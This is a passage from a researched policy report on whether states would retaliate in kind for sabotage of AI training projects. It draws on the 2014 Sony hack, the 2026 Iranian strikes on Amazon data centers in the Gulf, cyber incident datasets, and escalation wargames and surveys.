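The evidence that Shields set out in 2018 is much more detailed. The FBI used about 100 search warrants to examine roughly 1,000 email and social media accounts. It traced a scan of a Sony website on September 22, 2014, to a North Korean internet address, and found that the Sony hackers shared accounts and devices with the people who stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016. US prosecutors used this evidence to charge Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean government programmer, and charged two more North Koreans in 2021. No court has tested the evidence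 at trial, and North Korea denies any part in the attack. Still, the evidence makes it very unlikely that disgruntled employees did it. It is not publicly known how high in the government the order came from.

State B could easily be in the FBI's position after the sabotage of a training run. Its best evidence may come from its own spies inside A's networks, and publishing that evidence would show A where to look for them. If B had planned to use the same access to sabotage A's cluster, it might also lose its means of retaliation.

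### Washington's response

On December 19 Obama promised that the United States would "respond proportionally," at a time and in a manner of its choosing. In a CNN interview broadcast two days later, he called the attack very costly "cyber vandalism" rather than an act of war.

The government had no settled category for the attack. The FBI's severe statement placed it "outside the bounds of acceptable state behavior" but did not specify a response. DeSimone and Horton point out that it was more than vandalism, since the hackers had prepared for months and stolen a great deal of data. *The 2014 Sony Hack and the Role of International Law* (2017) goes further and describes it as arguably an orchestrated attack on the United States, although the target and the damage looked nothing like those of traditional warfare. Lawyers still disagree about how to classify such attacks. "Vandalism" was a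 convenient word for a president who did not want to use force, because nobody expects a country to go to war over vandalism. Using it also signaled to other governments that they could destroy thousands of an American company's computers and remain well below the threshold for a military response.

On December 22 North Korea lost its internet connection for about eight hours. This might have been American retaliation, since a State Department spokeswoman had said that some US responses would be visible and others might not be. Hacking groups also claimed responsibility. But the outage could have been an accident, because the country had only four networks, all connected through China, while Taiwan, with a similar population, had 5,030. Dyn, a company that monitors internet traffic, thought the pattern fitted either an attack on a fragile network or a power failure, and North Korea had about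 15 more outages between January and May 2015. DeSimone and Horton call the evidence inconclusive. The outage was a weak warning to North Korea's leaders, because they might have blamed it on their own power supply, unless Washington told them privately that it was responsible.

The acknowledged response came on January 2, 2015, when the United States imposed sanctions on three North Korean organizations and ten individuals. *Talking Loud and Carrying a Small Stick* (2015), published by 38 North, a website that specializes in North Korea, criticizes this as too little after such strong public statements. Sharp calls the sanctions mostly symbolic, and North Korea had already been under American sanctions for six decades.

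DeSimone and Horton see some value in the public accusation itself, because the hackers stopped making threats after it, though they had not stopped when private companies accused North Korea earlier in December. But the hackers had also just got what they asked for, since Sony had canceled the film's release two days before the public accusation. They did not resume their threats when the film came out after all, which is consistent with the accusation having some effect. Any effect didn't last, since Shields attributes both the Bangladesh theft and WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world in 2017 and demanded ransoms, to the same group.

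### Coercing a company without its government

Sony gave in before the US government had decided how to respond. The government said very little in public until the threat to cinemas on December 16, and Sony had already cancelled the film's release by the time officials named North Korea. Obama wanted the country to be seen to resist blackmail, but cinema owners worried about the consequences for them if someone attacked an audience. An AI company under similar pressure could pause a training run or withdraw a model within hours, while officials were still working out who was behind the threats.

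The hackers also found companies that were easier to frighten than Sony. Three weeks after losing half its computers on November 24, the studio still planned to release the film. The plan collapsed when cinemas pulled out over a threat of physical violence, which the hackers could make credible by pointing to what they had already done. Another studio, New Regency, dropped a planned thriller set in North Korea without being attacked. AI developers rely on cloud providers, power companies and insurers much as Sony relied on cinemas, and any of these might withdraw even if the developer were willing to carry on.

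Analysts disagree about how well the coercion worked. On the day Sony canceled the release, *This Comedy Writes its Own Sequel as Tragedy* (2014), a post on a University of California, San Diego, website, called the hack the first major and successful use of cyber operations to change someone's behavior in a very public way. Sony reversed the decision within a week. Sharp still counts the operation as largely a success, because fewer people saw the film than otherwise would have, Sony lost money and a senior executive, and North Korea lost almost nothing. He is probably right about Sony and the other studios. But if North Korea wanted to keep the film from its own people, it failed. Pirated copies arrived from China within two days of the online release, and activists later sent thousands more over the border by balloon.

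### Why the United States could not answer in kind

North Korea had no film studio worth attacking in return and hardly any private industry, so DeSimone and Horton conclude that the United States could not have deterred the attack by threatening to retaliate in kind. They add that the United States would be unlikely to adopt a policy of attacking private companies even if its adversary had them. China has plenty of AI companies and data centers to attack, so only this reluctance to target private companies would be an obstacle there. A state with a small AI project, or none, would be in North Korea's position and could attack an American laboratory without worrying about retaliation in kind.

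In *North Korea and the Sony Hack*, a 2015 analysis for the East-West Center, Haggard and Lindsay relate the attack to the stability-instability paradox, in which two sides that are confident neither will start a major war have more freedom to try smaller provocations. North Korea had used that freedom against South Korea for decades, and with the Sony attack it did the same to a company on American soil. Haggard and Lindsay don't think any government can deter all such harassment, but they think it can make limited attacks less attractive by changing how much ambiguity an attacker can hide behind.

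The case has limits as a guide to reciprocal sabotage. North Korea was objecting to a film, and nobody had sabotaged its equipment, so the attack cannot show how a government would respond to the loss of a training run. Sony could also undo most of its concession by releasing the film a week later, whereas a developer that abandons a training run for several months may not catch up. The studio was an American subsidiary of a Japanese company. In the summer of 2014 Hirai worried about enraging a hostile neighbor of Japan, but the US government investigated the attack, named the culprit and imposed the sanctions. An American company's data center in the Gulf also involves two governments, and neither may be sure which should respond to an attack.

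## What happened to data centers in the 2026 war with Iran?

On March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and damaged a third in Bahrain. Iran struck Amazon's facilities in Bahrain again in April and July, and some customers permanently lost data. American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed data centers in Tehran. Iran also threatened dozens of other American technology sites in the region, including a huge AI campus still under construction. The war is good evidence of what cheap drones can do to a data center, but weaker evidence about retaliation in kind, because Iran usually said it was responding to something other than an attack on its own data centers.

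### The first strikes on Amazon

The bombing of February 28 killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and senior commanders, according to China Daily (2026). Iran responded with missiles and drones, many of them aimed at Gulf states that host American military bases. Before sunrise on March 1, Shahed drones, which explode on impact, struck two UAE sites belonging to Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Debris from a nearby strike damaged an AWS site in Bahrain the same morning, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI. The Uptime Institute, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, considers the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, a company that rents out computing from very large data centers.

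Most accounts date all three strikes to March 1, but some give the date as March 2, including *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026), an article by lawyers who advise technology companies. The confusion probably comes from Amazon's announcements. The company at first said only that "objects" had struck one UAE data center on March 1, then confirmed late on March 2 that drones had damaged all three sites (Fortune, 2026). w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* places the other two strikes on March 2.

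The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused more damage. Amazon's basic computing, storage and database services failed across much of the UAE region. The outages spread to three large UAE banks, the payments firms Hubpay and Alaan, and the ride and delivery app Careem.

### Why the backups failed

Amazon divides its cloud into regions, and each region into availability zones. A zone is a data center, or a group of them, with its own power, cooling and network connections, some distance from the other zones. Some customers keep copies of their systems in more than one zone so that a fire or power failure in one doesn't interrupt their service. According to Tom's Hardware, the design can withstand the loss of one zone, but the strikes disabled two of the three in the UAE region.

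One surviving zone out of three may not be enough to keep a service running. Systems that keep three copies of a database commonly accept a change only after two copies have recorded it, so they may stop working even though one copy is intact. The last zone also probably didn't have enough spare machines for everyone who suddenly needed them. More fundamentally, keeping copies in several zones works best when failures are independent, as most accidents are, but an attacker who has found one of a company's buildings can look for the others.

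Amazon's Bahrain region lost one zone in March, when its power failed. A second zone went down in April, which took the whole region offline, according to Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*. An attacker can do this without reaching the servers. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, points out that a data center can be shut down completely by knocking out some of its chillers, the large cooling units that often stand outside.

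On September 15, six months after the first strikes, Amazon announced that it could not recover data that customers had stored only in its Bahrain region or only in one zone of its UAE region. It was still working on the other two UAE zones. In a statement quoted in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026), the company said the damage exceeded what even services spread over several zones were "designed to withstand."

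*AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that most customers had already moved to other regions by restoring backups or copying whatever they could still reach. A bank with a backup in Europe could therefore start again, but one whose only copies were in Bahrain could lose everything, even if it had spread them across several zones there. Amazon said it was replacing the damaged equipment in the UAE and that in early 2027, almost a year after the first attack, it would give news of its plans for Bahrain.

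A distant backup would also save an AI developer's model weights, but if drones disabled its largest cluster, the developer might have nowhere to continue training.

### Tehran's data centers and Bank Sepah

Much less is known about attacks on Iran's data centers. Hickey and colleagues write that on March 5, American and Israeli forces "reportedly bombed at least two data centers in Tehran in response" to the attack on Amazon, but they don't name the sites or describe the damage. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) partly supports this account. It reports that the United States attacked an Iranian data center in response to Iran's strikes, but it mentions only one and gives no date.

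The next attack is better documented. Early on March 11 a missile hit a building of Bank Sepah, a state-owned bank, in Tehran. Iran International, a London-based outlet that opposes the Iranian government, reported in *Missile hit Sepah Bank digital security center in Tehran* (2026) that the missile destroyed the bank's digital security center while the bank was processing salaries for the armed forces. Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi called the building a branch "full of employees" and promised retribution. Both descriptions may be true, but each suited the side that used it. The Jerusalem Post noted that online banking was already down because of an apparent cyberattack the day before, so the missile cannot account for the whole outage.

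IranWire's *Missile Strike Hits Bank Sepah Branch in Tehran, IRGC Warns of Retaliation* (2026) reports that a spokesman for Iran's military headquarters said the attack had given the Revolutionary Guard a "free hand" against economic centers. The Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces, was behind the 2012 attacks on American banks. On the day of the spokesman's statement, Tasnim, a news agency with ties to the Guard, published a list of about 30 sites in the Gulf and Israel that it called "enemy technology infrastructure." Desmarais (2026) reports that the sites belonged to companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and Palantir. Tasnim said that the conflict was expanding into "infrastructure warfare" and that Iran's targets were expanding with it.

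It is unclear how official the list was. CNN attributes it to the Guard, but Oman Observer's *Iran signals it will hit US, Israeli economic and tech targets* notes that Tasnim cited no source. The list named targets that Iran might attack, and most of them are not known to have been attacked.

### The April deadline

The Guard made a more definite threat on March 31. In a statement on its own news channel, it named 18 American companies as "legitimate targets," according to The Next Web's *Iran’s Revolutionary Guards just named 18 US tech firms as military targets* (2026). Capacity's *Iran’s IRGC lists US tech firms as ‘potential targets’* (2026) reports that the Guard accused them of helping to plan and monitor American strikes. The list included not only cloud providers but also companies such as Apple, Tesla and Boeing. The Guard set a deadline of 8 p.m. on April 1 and told employees and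 people living nearby to leave.

On April 1 Iran hit the Hamala headquarters of Batelco, a Bahraini telecom company, which housed equipment for Amazon. The strike started fires, according to Al Bawaba's *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle’s Dubai data center*. Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* reports that Amazon declined to comment. Serious damage is plausible, though, because a second zone in Bahrain failed that month.

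The next day the Guard announced that it had struck an Oracle data center in Dubai and "destroyed" Amazon's facility in Bahrain. IntelliNews (2026) could not verify either claim, and neither company commented immediately. On April 3 the Dubai Media Office called the report about Oracle false. Neither the Guard nor Dubai is a reliable source here, because the Guard needed to show that it was serious about the public deadline it had just set, and Dubai needed to reassure investors. Nothing published since has settled whether the Oracle strike happened, so it should not be counted as an established attack.

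Iran also threatened Stargate UAE, the OpenAI-backed part of a planned AI campus in Abu Dhabi. At first, it reportedly tied the threat to possible American attacks on Iranian power plants. Of the well-known targets that Iran attacked or threatened, only Stargate UAE was being built specifically for AI. The whole campus is planned to draw 5 gigawatts. The existing data centers in the six Gulf monarchies have a combined capacity of about 2 gigawatts, according to figures in *Drones Hit Persian Gulf Data Centers*. No strike on the campus is publicly known.

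### The strike on Sharif University

In the early hours of April 6, an airstrike hit the Information and Communication Technology Center of Sharif University of Technology in Tehran. The university's president, Massoud Tajrishy, blamed the United States and Israel in an open letter to other universities. He wrote that the strike had destroyed servers and research data accumulated over decades, and that more than thirty academic institutions had been hit in five weeks. His account comes from one side in the war and from an institution appealing for support.

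If the description is accurate, the attack was probably closer to the sabotage of an AI laboratory than anything Iran did to Amazon was, because it hit a research institution's own computers and destroyed work in progress. A cloud company's customers can move to another region, but a university that keeps its archive in one building may have no second copy. The attackers' motive is unknown. They may have wanted to damage Iranian computing research or believed that the center did military work.

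Tajrishy asked the other universities for public condemnation and for stronger protection of academic sites. He did not call for retaliation.

### July and the threats since

Iran and the United States agreed to a ceasefire on June 17, but it collapsed after Iran allegedly attacked three ships near the Strait of Hormuz on July 7. Each side then retaliated for the other's latest attack. On July 21 Iran struck Amazon's data center in Bahrain again, this time with cruise missiles, and state media said it had been "destroyed," the same word they had used in April. The Guard described the strike as a response to the American bombing of a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*.

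Amazon did not confirm the strike. CNN describes satellite images that showed extensive damage to the site, although earlier attacks may have caused some of it. Iran's cruise missiles seem not to have affected customers, because the data center was already out of service and Amazon had moved its customers elsewhere months before.

The threats had broadened by October, when Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, warned that undersea cables, data centers and AI facilities across the region could be attacked. *Iran threatens Gulf data centres* (2026), in the Dominican Republic Post, reported the warning on October 13. A day later, *Inside America’s $2 trillion digital footprint in West Asia* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV, repeated it and presented such attacks as a consequence of further American aggression.

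Rezaei went further in a CNN interview that other outlets reported on November 30. He said that if President Trump resumed military action, Iran could attack the data centers that American companies are building in the region and cause the "greatest economic crisis of the century." "The heart of the U.S. economy is now right under our feet," he said (Cook, 2026, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*). No such attack is publicly known to have happened by early December.

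Rezaei's prediction of catastrophe is hard to take seriously. Stephen N R, in *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare*, a Gulf News analysis, points out that Rezaei offered no evidence for it, that Gulf states have shown they can intercept many missiles and drones, and that the International Energy Agency expects the United States itself to have about half the world's data center market by 2030. But the threat of attack may still be credible, since Iran has already hit Amazon's sites several times and may be able to hit a half-built campus too.

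### Why Iran chose data centers

Joseph Jarnecki and Noah Sylvia of RUSI think it highly likely that Iran hit the UAE sites on purpose. Iran's other strikes in the Gulf had been fairly precise, and a data center is a large target. The outcome supports their view, since Amazon's zones are separate sites and stray drones would be unlikely to hit two of them within about a day. The case is weaker for the first strike in Bahrain, where Amazon said a drone had come down close to its building. Iranian media called that strike deliberate, but only after the damage was public.

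Jarnecki and Sylvia offer three reasons why Iran might have done it. The first is to impose costs. Gulf governments have spent heavily to attract American technology companies, and drones over Dubai damage the region's reputation as a safe place to invest. These companies also drive much of the growth in the US stock market, so attacking them puts pressure on Trump.

A second possible aim was to disrupt military computing. Iran's Fars News Agency said the strike in Bahrain was meant to identify the role of such centers in the enemy's military and intelligence work, which implies that Iran didn't already know it. RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the United States or Israel was using these particular sites.

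The third reason is disruption for its own sake. When people cannot pay for groceries or reach their bank, the war affects them even if no strikes land nearby. Iran could also have had several of these aims at once, or simply have wanted to show what it could do.

Iranian commanders had reason to regard American cloud companies as part of the military campaign against them. US forces use Amazon's cloud, and *Drones Hit Persian Gulf Data Centers* cites a Washington Post report that Anthropic's model Claude was part of a system that helped select more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. But Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers* quotes legal researchers who point out that the United States generally requires its cloud providers to keep military data on American soil or on its own bases, and who knew of no special permission to move it to the Gulf. A contractor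 for the US Air Force told reporters that some contractor data and other non-operational data might have been affected. It is not publicly known whether the strikes disrupted any military work, but they did not stop the bombing.

The Georgia Tech article, by a doctoral student who studies technology and international security, gives a more modest account. Iran fired thousands of missiles and drones at the UAE and Bahrain, but only four had hit data centers by the time of writing. Others hit airports and hotels. Iran may have been punishing the UAE for its ties to Washington, and may have hit data centers because they were big and fragile and had no air defenses of their own. This is compatible with RUSI's view that the strikes were deliberate, since an attacker can choose a target because it is easy to hit.

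The July strike is the best evidence of Iran's motive. Amazon's customers had already left Bahrain, so Iran could not have expected to interrupt their work, and the offline data center was of little use to the US military. The remaining explanation is that Iran wanted to impose costs on Amazon and the Gulf states and send a message to other companies.

There are signs that Iran's attacks affected plans for data centers in the Gulf. In September, six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plan for a 5-gigawatt campus. Four of them said that it would probably become a network of data centers across the country instead of a single site. Officials were also considering air defenses and putting some buildings underground, according to *Exclusive-UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (Cornwell, Ayyub and Azhari, 2026). Insurance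 for data centers in the region has also become harder to get. But the UAE has not given up the project, and there is no sign that American companies' losses in the Gulf changed American decisions about the war.

### Which strikes were retaliation in kind?

Within about five weeks, each side had hit computing facilities that mattered to the other. The reasons that each side gave, or that others reported, mostly don't fit an exchange in kind, although the attacks resemble one.

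| Date | Target | What the strike was said to answer | In kind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Amazon in the UAE and Bahrain | The bombing of Iran | No |
| March 5 | Data centers in Tehran (reported) | The strikes on Amazon | Yes, if the report is right |
| March 11 | Bank Sepah in Tehran | No known statement | Unclear |
| April 1–2 | Amazon in Bahrain; Oracle in Dubai (disputed) | Killings of Iranians | No |
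| April 6 | Sharif University's computing center | No known statement | Unclear |
| July 21 | Amazon in Bahrain | The bombing of the Darkhovin nuclear site | No |

The March 5 bombing is the only clear candidate for reciprocal sabotage, and the only evidence that it was retaliation is the phrase "in response" in one legal article. The United States and Israel had been bombing Tehran for five days before the reported strike. Tehran's data centers may have been on their target lists from the beginning, in which case they would have bombed them even if Iran had not attacked Amazon.

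The Guard linked the strikes of April 1 and 2 to assassinations in Iran and accused the companies of helping to carry out the killings, according to Ynetnews' *Iran claims wave of strikes on US tech giants*. On that account, Amazon was a target because it was an accomplice. Iran did not claim to be retaliating in kind, although it could have, since its own data centers had reportedly been bombed and a bank's computing center destroyed.

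The stated reason for the timing of the July strike was Darkhovin, and the stated reason for the choice of target was Amazon's services to US military intelligence, which the Guard cited in a Telegram post. The strike was cross-domain retaliation, although an Iranian official might call it proportionate because a power plant and a data center are both expensive infrastructure. The threat against Stargate was also cross-domain if an attack on Iran's power plants was to trigger it. Rezaei's threat covers any new American attack.

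Tasnim's list of March 11 is a harder case because it came out on the day of the attack on Bank Sepah. Iran's government said the building was a bank branch, which would make a bank the natural target for a reply in kind. Iran International reported that it was a computing center, which would make the technology companies on the list a closer match. Iran used the first description but threatened both kinds of target. A government that wants to retaliate can often define the original attack broadly enough to cover whatever it can hit.

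That ability explains much of what Iran did. Its Shahed drones could not reach Virginia, but they could reach Amazon data centers in countries that hosted American forces. The 2012 attack on Saudi Aramco may have followed the same logic. In both cases much of the harm fell on third countries, and in 2026 it fell on people in the UAE and Bahrain.

Like the Russian and Ukrainian strikes on data centers, the war is a poor guide to whether state B would retaliate for covert sabotage in peacetime, because the United States, Israel and Iran were already fighting openly and the Guard claimed responsibility.

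Amazon's Gulf sites mostly provided general cloud computing to banks, shops and government offices. None of the targets was a frontier training cluster, and no frontier model is publicly known to have lost training time because of the attacks. Iran has no frontier project that the United States could have set back in return, so the Sharif strike, which destroyed research computing, could not have changed which country was ahead in AI.

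## How often do states answer sabotage in kind?

In a count of 272 known cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016, the target state answered about a third with a cyber operation of its own. It answered about half of the operations that were intended to damage or destroy something. Most of the replies were minor. These rates are a better guide to ordinary behavior than the attacks on Aramco, Sony or the Gulf data centers, which are famous partly because they were unusual. But the count leaves out secret replies and replies by other means, and hardly any of the operations hit something that a government thought would decide which country was more powerful.

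### What the incident data show

These rates come from the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset, a list of publicly known cyber operations that American political scientists began compiling in 2010. "Dyadic" means that each entry concerns a pair of states. *How We Stopped Worrying about Cyber Doom and Started Collecting Data* (Valeriano and Maness, 2018) explains the coding rules. The two states must be rivals with a recent history of hostility, and the attacker must be a government or someone acting with its approval. The target can be a government body, a major media organization, or a company that is critical or part of the country's security apparatus, so a leading AI developer would probably qualify. The coders require two verifiable sources attributing the incident to a state, and they wait at least a year before coding it to be confident about who did what to whom.

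*The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (Valeriano and Jensen, 2019) uses version 1.5 of the data to count how often the victim replied by cyber means within a year. It sorts the operations into three types. Disruption is harassment that takes little effort, such as a denial-of-service attack. Espionage steals information. Degradation damages or destroys networks or what they control, so it is the closest to sabotage.

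| Type of operation | Recorded, 2000–2016 | Drew a cyber reply within a year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | 89 | 30 | 34% |
| Espionage | 148 | 41 | 28% |
| Degradation | 35 | 17 | 49% |
| All | 272 | 88 | 32% |

Sabotage therefore drew a reply more often than spying did, although 35 cases are too few to be sure how large the difference is. Most replies were mild. Of the 17 replies to degradation, 11 scored 3 or less on the dataset's severity scale, which runs from 1 for probing a network to 10 for mass death.

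In Valeriano and Jensen's table, 30 of the 88 replies were more severe than the operation they answered. They conclude that states tend to match the severity of the original attack and rarely exceed it, but "rarely" is too strong given that share. Still, 20 of those 30 replies answered operations rated 1 or 2 for severity, which almost any serious reply would exceed. Of the 67 operations rated 4 or higher, only one drew a more severe cyber reply. The victims of the worst attacks usually made no visible cyber reply or replied at the same level or below.

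Valeriano and Jensen count 35 retaliations above a low level, and 25 of them were American responses to repeated Russian and Chinese operations. American hackers typically watched the intruders' networks for some time before striking at a specific threat. Few other states could do this, so the overall rate of retaliation may be a poor guide to how a less capable victim would behave.

None of this measures retaliation in kind as strictly as the case of states A and B requires. The dataset counts any cyber reply, so it would include B defacing a ministry's website after A sabotaged a training cluster. It also counts a reply only within the same pair of states. If Iran wiped Saudi Aramco's computers because of what the United States or Israel had done, the attack would not count as a reply to either of them. But rivals hack each other all the time, so some of the operations recorded as replies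 might have happened anyway.

A newer version of the dataset covers 433 incidents up to 2020. According to the Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*, 61 percent were espionage and only 10.7 percent degradation, and none scored above 6 for severity. The victim made a concession in 2.8 percent of incidents. If B retaliates by cyber means to make A promise to stop, it will be trying something that has seldom worked.

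*Operationalizing cyber conflict escalation* (Arfaoui, Engebretson and Harrath, 2026) labels 33 of 54 publicly documented campaigns from 2007 to 2025 as escalatory, based on each campaign's impact, its links to a state and to a crisis, and whether it was sustained. This is not a rate of retaliation, because a campaign can meet all of these conditions without anyone having retaliated for it. Earlier work mostly looked for military crises and armed conflict, so the study does show how much the amount of "escalation" found depends on the definition.

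### Israel and Iran

The clearest exchange of cyberattacks on infrastructure was in 2020. In late April, hackers broke into the control systems of several Israeli water and sewage facilities. Israeli officials said they had stopped the attack before it interrupted the water supply. Western officials told newspapers that Iran was responsible and that the hackers had tried to change the water's chlorine level, which could have made people ill. Iran denied involvement.

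On May 9, about two weeks later, computers that direct ships, trucks and containers at Iran's Shahid Rajaee port crashed. The Washington Post obtained satellite photographs showing miles of stationary traffic on the roads to the port, and ships still waiting offshore days later. Iranian officials said the hackers had damaged only some private operators' systems. The newspaper's sources attributed the attack to Israel and thought it was retaliation for the attack on the water system. Israel did not officially confirm this.

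Even this exchange was only loosely in kind. Both attacks used computers against civilian infrastructure, but one was aimed at drinking water and the other at trade. Israel apparently chose a target that it could disrupt visibly without killing anyone. The reply probably deterred no one. Israel's water authority reported two more attacks on small water installations that summer, though the public evidence does not establish who carried them out. Neither attack did any damage.

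Later attacks on Iranian companies did more damage, and it is harder to say what provoked them. In June 2022 a group calling itself Predatory Sparrow claimed attacks on three Iranian steelmakers, which it described as a response to Iranian aggression. It published video that appeared to show machinery at Khuzestan Steel spilling molten metal and starting a fire, but the company's chief executive said the attack had failed. Many analysts suspect the group works for Israel, which has never admitted this. Eight days before the attacks, hackers whom Israeli officials suspected of being Iranian had set off false rocket sirens in Jerusalem and Eilat. Wrecking a steel mill takes far longer than eight days to prepare, so the sirens can at most have affected the timing.

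In June 2025, during a 12-day war between Israel and Iran, the hacking group Predatory Sparrow claimed to have destroyed data at Iran's state-owned Bank Sepah. A day later it took about $90 million in cryptocurrency from Nobitex, Iran's largest exchange, and destroyed it by sending it to addresses that nobody can open. Iran was already firing missiles at Israeli cities, and it cut most of its population off from the internet, partly to protect itself from further hacking. No comparable Iranian attack on an Israeli bank or exchange became public at the time. Iran may have tried and failed, or seen little point in hacking a bank when it could launch missiles.

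Iran has also been the target of a cross-domain reply. Iranian hackers attacked Albania in 2022 because it had hosted a conference of a banned Iranian opposition group. Albania considered invoking NATO's collective defense clause and then expelled Iran's diplomats, according to the Modern War Institute. A count that included only cyber replies would record no response from Albania.

### Wargames and surveys

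Unlike incident data, experiments can test how people respond to the same crisis with and without a cyberattack. Jensen and Valeriano ran one of the largest such experiments, reported in the Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (2019). In the winter of 2018–19, the polling company YouGov presented about 1,000 adults each in the United States, Russia and Israel with a crisis between Green and Purple, two fictional nuclear-armed rivals with a territorial dispute. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four versions, which differed in whether a cyber incident had helped trigger the crisis and whether Green could respond by cyber means. Respondents then advised Green to de-escalate, respond proportionally or escalate.

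Among Americans, 9.9 percent chose to escalate, compared with 15.8 percent of Russians and 5.5 percent of Israelis. The American share stayed between 8.4 and 11 percent in all four versions, so a cyber trigger made little difference. Americans most often chose a proportional response, at 51 percent, while 51 percent of Russians wanted to de-escalate. Having cyber options did affect which proportional response Americans preferred, with 110 choosing a show of military force when they had no cyber options and 66 when they did. Jensen and Valeriano infer that cyber operations give governments an "offramp," a way to respond without using their armed forces.

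A smaller survey, of 800 people recruited online, gave similar results. About 52 percent chose to de-escalate, 30 percent preferred a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 percent wanted an escalatory offensive response (The Monkey Cage, *Frankly, the United States is under attack*, 2018). Kreps and Schneider (2019) also found Americans less willing to support military retaliation for a cyberattack than for a physical attack they considered about as large.

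These respondents were members of the public and had nothing at stake. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organization that advises the US government, makes the more basic objection that the studies behind the offramp claim were not designed to test whether cyber operations calm a crisis. Green's advisers chose a response, but nobody then played Purple and reacted to it. The surveys are therefore decent evidence that people don't want to escalate over a cyberattack, but poor evidence about what happens after a state has retaliated with one.

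Wargames come closer to real decisions because the players have to deal with each other. The Atlantic Council report cites Jacquelyn Schneider's review of games played between 2011 and 2016, in which government officials used offensive cyber weapons only after conventional strikes had begun. Some feared that using them earlier would raise the risk of nuclear war. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a later game with 580 players about a crisis between nuclear powers. The game varied whether a team had secret access to the enemy's nuclear command systems and whether its own systems were vulnerable. Fear about their own weaknesses did not push players into using nuclear weapons first. The greater danger came from teams that were overconfident in their secret access and planned more aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces.

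That result is relevant to state B because a government that believes its hackers can reliably disable A's best cluster may be more willing to retaliate than one that is unsure, and that belief may be wrong.

### Why the record may understate retaliation

Secret retaliation is the most obvious gap in the data. If B corrupts a training run in A and A's engineers blame a software bug, no dataset will include it. Fast16, the program that quietly altered calculations in Iran, escaped public analysis for many years. Valeriano and Maness accept that some operations remain unknown but argue that enough of them surface over time to form a representative sample. This is plausible for espionage campaigns, which security companies have a commercial interest in exposing, but less so for sabotage designed to look like an accident. Valeriano and Maness also doubt that an operation can coerce a victim who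 never notices it, but B might retaliate for reasons other than coercion.

Valeriano and Jensen acknowledge in a note that the 184 operations without a cyber reply may have drawn responses of other kinds. Valeriano and Maness describe a study by Kostyuk and Zhukov of 1,841 cyber events during the fighting in Ukraine between 2013 and 2016. It found no pattern of escalation in the cyberattacks, but conventional attacks did provoke reprisals in kind. A drone strike on a data center may therefore be much more likely to draw a reply in kind than a cyberattack on the same building.

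Some scholars also dispute that states are showing restraint when they don't retaliate. According to Lawfare's summary of their theory, Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett argue that states' hackers are in constant contact and that continuous action, not restraint, keeps their competition stable. If they are right, asking whether one operation answered another may be the wrong way to study the subject, because each side would have been hacking the other anyway.

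### Would an AI project be different?

Valeriano and Maness think the small stakes of most incidents only partly explain why states hold back. They add that cyber weapons have limited effects, can spread to civilian systems, and can be copied by the victim and used against the attacker. These reasons would also apply to an attack on a training cluster. Stuxnet supports the restraint thesis too, because Iran's known responses were milder than the attack, even though it hit a program that Iran's leaders prized. Valeriano (2020), in *Managing Escalation Under Layered Cyber Deterrence*, even calls Stuxnet de-escalatory, because Israel was pressing for air strikes on the same plant at the time.

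Writers who expect AI to be different, such as Mazarr, start from what the victim stands to lose. A government whose ministry is hacked loses some data and some pride. A government that believes its rival is months from superintelligence may think a three-month delay will end its independence, and that it has to respond before those months run out. Iran could wait, because slower enrichment did not give the United States or Israel a lead Iran could never close.

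*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), by Buchanan and Cunningham, notes that studies have found little correlation between cyberattacks and escalation. But it warns that a state that discovers an intruder during a crisis may expect a severe attack and use force before any sabotage has happened, even if the intruder was only spying. An AI developer that finds foreign code in its training cluster could put its government in this position.

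Valeriano himself lists circumstances in which he would expect restraint to weaken. A technologically superior state might provoke a weaker one that feels it has to regain control, or a state might attack the same victim repeatedly, so that grievances accumulate. Sabotage of AI projects could easily meet the second condition. If corrupting one training run delays B by three months, A has to corrupt another three months later to keep B behind, and B's government is likely to lose patience as the attacks continue.

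The existing evidence can't settle the disagreement, because the two sides differ about attacks that have not publicly happened. A better experiment could help by describing the same damage to every participant, such as a ruined training run with no casualties, and varying only whether the victim's leaders believe the delay will let their rival take a permanent lead. If support for retaliation hardly changes, the restraint thesis probably extends to AI. If it rises sharply, the low rates in the incident data reflect how little most victims had lost. The participants should include officials, and a second team should play the attacker and respond.

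Declassified records of how governments responded to the sabotage of programs they considered vital would also help, particularly if they revealed replies that nobody had noticed. The first discovered sabotage of a frontier training run would be stronger evidence than either. The mere fact that the victim replied would prove little, because states already answer about half of known degradation operations. The severity of the reply would be more informative, since destroying a training cluster would break from the pattern since 2000 in a way that defacing a website or stealing a few files would not.

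## What could a sabotaged state strike, and would it restore the balance?

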